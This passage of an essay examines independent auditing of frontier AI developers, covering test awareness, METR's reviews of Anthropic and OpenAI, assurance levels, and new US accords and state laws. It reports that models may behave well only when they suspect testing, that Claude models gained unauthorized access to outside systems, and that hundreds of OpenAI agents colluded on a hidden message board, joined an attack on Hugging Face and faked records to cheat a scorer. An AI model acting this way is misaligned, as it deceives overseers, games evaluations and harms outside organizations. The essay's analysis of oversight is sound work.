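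How much less the tests show depends on how often suspicion changed the model's behavior. Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests, but suspicion might explain its good behavior in some of them. Only the remaining tests are clear evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. The table applies the 3/*n* rule from buyers' trials to those tests.

| Tests in which suspicion might explain good behavior | Tests that still count | 95% upper bound on the failure rate when the model suspects nothing |
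|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 43% | 1,710 | 0.18% |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% |

In Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal state, and an AI judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. AISI's 96 percent includes cases in which the model merely considered whether it was being tested. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

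The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. AISI and Anthropic agree that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, which was the most aggressive model they tested in the fake-accounts scenario. But XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

A model that always suspected it was being tested wouldn't necessarily be safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A model that mistakes a real situation for an exercise may do damage that it would otherwise avoid.

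Watching models do real work would be the equivalent of a road test. Developers often have one AI model monitor another's actions and written reasoning, but AISI found that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### A claim of low risk and METR's review

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, gives the previous rating as "very low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, so even an honest developer can be wrong about its own safeguards.

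Anthropic supports its rating with eight claims. Three of these are that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that undetected severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser problems. The company lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

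METR, an independent evaluation organization, reviewed the rating in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

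The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That kind of reassurance doesn't last long as models become more capable. In the invented example, if a new model had a 60 percent chance of being able to act unnoticed instead of 10 percent, the overall risk would be six times as high with the same safeguards.

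Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A finding of low risk is good evidence only if the method would probably have produced a different result had the risk been high.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. Two assessment methods each give a low-risk result in 95 percent of cases where the risk is low. When the risk is high, the first method still gives a low-risk result in 5 percent of cases, and the second does so in 60 percent. After a low-risk result, the chance that the risk is high falls to 0.6 percent with the first method but only to 6.6 percent with the second.

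The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, which is a good reason to let an outsider read the withheld material.

### More access, but less to publish

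In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A verdict of "low risk" alone would have left out the second finding.

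In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers advance faster. The terms allowed METR to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it.

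The reviewers who saw only one document could publish everything they wrote, but the team with far better access had to leave out much of the evidence that had persuaded it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't judge which interpretation is right, so the audit itself becomes a credence good. A second team with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing secrets, much as independent colleges checked the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

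### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report "low risk" with very different degrees of confidence if one read a single document and the other spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification. The last column of the table is an inference from their definitions.

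| Level | What auditors can examine | Confidence | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company about a particular system | Limited, because much of it rests on the company's word | False or incomplete information, and dangers elsewhere in the company |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering more of the company | Higher, with less reliance on the company's statements | Problems that the company conceals from the auditors |
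| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Higher still | Elaborate deception by the company |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test the company's account thoroughly and continuously | High enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Dangers that the company doesn't know about |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. METR's October review was probably no higher than AAL-1, since it relied on a report that Anthropic had written. METR's November work seems closer to AAL-2.

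Even at AAL-4, auditors rule out deception only by the company, not by the model. A model that behaves well only when tested could fool both an honest developer and a thorough auditor. An AAL-4 audit would have exposed Volkswagen because people at the company knew about the software, but a model could acquire a hidden aim in training without anyone at the AI company knowing.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. METR's October verdict would then lapse once Anthropic had a substantially more capable model, because the verdict depended mainly on what the July models couldn't do.

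Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that stand to gain from more auditing, such as the testing company UL Solutions, METR and an AI insurance firm. That doesn't make the levels less useful, but it is a reason for someone else to decide which level the law should require.

### An inquiry on the company's terms

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack on Hugging Face, shows how much a company can shape an investigation without changing its findings. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits for the inquiry.

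They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test, and some had faked parts of their records to fool the software they thought would score them.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. It couldn't use the credits for salaries, so they gave it less reason to please OpenAI than a fee of the same size would have. But they made METR dependent on OpenAI's tools. Many of the transcripts METR analyzed were millions of tokens long, so it relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

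Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that this model belongs to the same family as the attackers. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the main collection, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself. METR's automated search found faked records in 96 transcripts but missed several other cases of tampering that the team found separately. A competitor's model might have been more independent, though OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted its confidential records on a competitor's servers.

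The agreed scope limited the inquiry more than the credits did:

| Questions METR investigated | Questions outside the scope |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what their instructions were | Whether the attack was part of a broader pattern |
| What the agents did and how they reasoned | How the behavior arose in training |
| Whether they worked together or hid their actions | Whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective |
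| Whether the test itself contributed to the behavior | Whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate |

Anyone judging whether OpenAI is safe would need answers to the questions in the right-hand column. OpenAI also chose the period covered, which ended on July 13, although agents continued to compromise its systems after that. METR had previously called for fuller investigations to trace such behavior to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes addressed the cause. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR thought these investigations could take weeks or months.

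OpenAI gave METR more help than it had first agreed to. The original plan was a single two-day visit. METR had only about 285 transcripts in its first two visits, roughly a fifth of the eventual total, and it substantially expanded and revised its report after each later visit. But METR could return only because OpenAI invited it, and a less cooperative company could have stopped after two days.

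METR also says that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and knew that its inquiry might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. It acknowledges that this pressure affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but says it stands by its conclusions. Those conclusions embarrassed OpenAI, so the inquiry was more than public relations. It is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it barely addresses whether OpenAI could prevent another attack.

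### Who will hire the new auditors

The US government has since persuaded SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire external auditors. The companies signed an accord with the White House in September and agreed on deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must hire its auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

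These pledges are voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The table compares the arrangement with METR's two earlier engagements. The entries on payment and dismissal under the accord assume that "hire" has its ordinary meaning.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's inquiry at OpenAI | Auditors under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
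| Who pays | Nobody, under METR's standard policy | Nobody, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 in credits | The company |
| Who can end the work early | Anthropic | OpenAI | The company |
| What the company can keep from the public | The whole review | Non-public information, but not the general scope and terms of the inquiry | Possibly everything, since no dated pledge requires publication |
| What is binding | The agreed terms | The agreed terms | Nothing in the accord itself |

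An auditor under the accord may therefore be less independent than METR was, because METR took no fee. The arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat, where plants hired their own pollution auditors. The accord could still have some indirect legal force, because a company that falsely announced it had passed an audit might face action from the FTC, or from California under SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

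California is focusing on who may act as an auditor. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that the governor signed on September 9. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

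SB 813 requires a state agency to certify the verification organizations by January 1, 2028, which is a year after the accord's deadline. The six companies will therefore probably hire their first auditors before the state has certified any.

StateScoop's account covers who may become an auditor but not who will choose, pay or dismiss one, or what an auditor must publish. If developers can pick any name from the state's list, certification will exclude incompetent auditors, but those on the list will still have a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's licensed auditors were lenient until a reform stopped plants from choosing and paying them and added checks.

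According to StateScoop, a law that the governor of Illinois signed in July requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. These developers can't avoid audits altogether, but if they choose their own auditors, they can replace a strict one every year.

The European Union relies more on experts chosen by public officials. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and Stan notes that the EU appointed 60 such experts in June. A developer can't dismiss these experts, but the arrangement will work only if they also get access to the developer's internal records and enough time to study them.

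Finding people who are both expert and independent will be difficult everywhere. *Trust but Verify: Implementing Frontier AI Policy in California and Beyond* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want financial disclosure, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and a separate body to supervise the auditors. Such rules would make it harder to recruit enough experts at first, because many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that build them.

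### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Even an audit that depends on the company's cooperation can uncover problems the company has missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and found three. In August, while gathering records for METR, its staff noticed a set of transcripts the search had overlooked. Anthropic found a fourth case there, then broadened its search to about 481 million transcripts but found no others as serious.

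Outsiders can also challenge a company's explanation of its own mistakes. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the configuration error explained the incidents better than any fault in its models' goals, and later retreated from that position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. Lawmakers would have been less likely to accept the company's original explanation if they had also had an auditor's account.

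Singer and colleagues argue more broadly for outside checks because AI changes so fast that early rules may be the wrong ones, while waiting for certainty may leave the public unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose the evidence and lets the government verify what they say. Under this approach, even an inconclusive audit helps lawmakers by showing what nobody yet knows how to measure.

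Other critics doubt that anyone can audit such claims yet. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's OpenAI inquiry but was writing for herself in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A model may also do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. She therefore worries that people are talking of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it.

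Her argument applies mainly to overall verdicts such as "the risk is low". An auditor can already check narrower statements, for example that a company monitors all of its internal agents or that a safeguard was running on a particular date. Evidence for the overall verdict should be public as far as possible, so that researchers can argue about the methods. But Anthropic's redactions show how strongly competition discourages companies from publishing it.

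In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) criticizes METR as an auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with people from some of those companies. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

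Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison supports Gyges, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings partly answers the worry about social ties, but Anthropic could still make METR leave.

A weak audit can also do harm by making people less careful. Suppose four of 20 AI systems have a dangerous flaw. Without audits, wary customers take precautions that prevent the damage in half of these cases, so two systems cause harm. If an audit finds one flaw and the developer fixes it, but customers stop taking precautions with the systems that passed, the other three flawed systems all cause harm. In this example, the audit has to find more than half of the flaws to reduce harm. TRUSTe's privacy seals posed a similar danger, since visitors could trust a certified site more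 than the seal's narrow standards justified.

Customers may keep up their precautions if they know how limited the audit was. METR's reports usually begin with what the company redacted and what access the reviewers had, but these details easily get lost. Mowshowitz's heading for the October review reads "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A developer that quoted only the last four words would report the verdict accurately but leave buyers far more confident than the reviewers were. Standard audit terms could prevent this by requiring any company that cites a verdict to state, in the same sentence, its assurance level and the models it covers.
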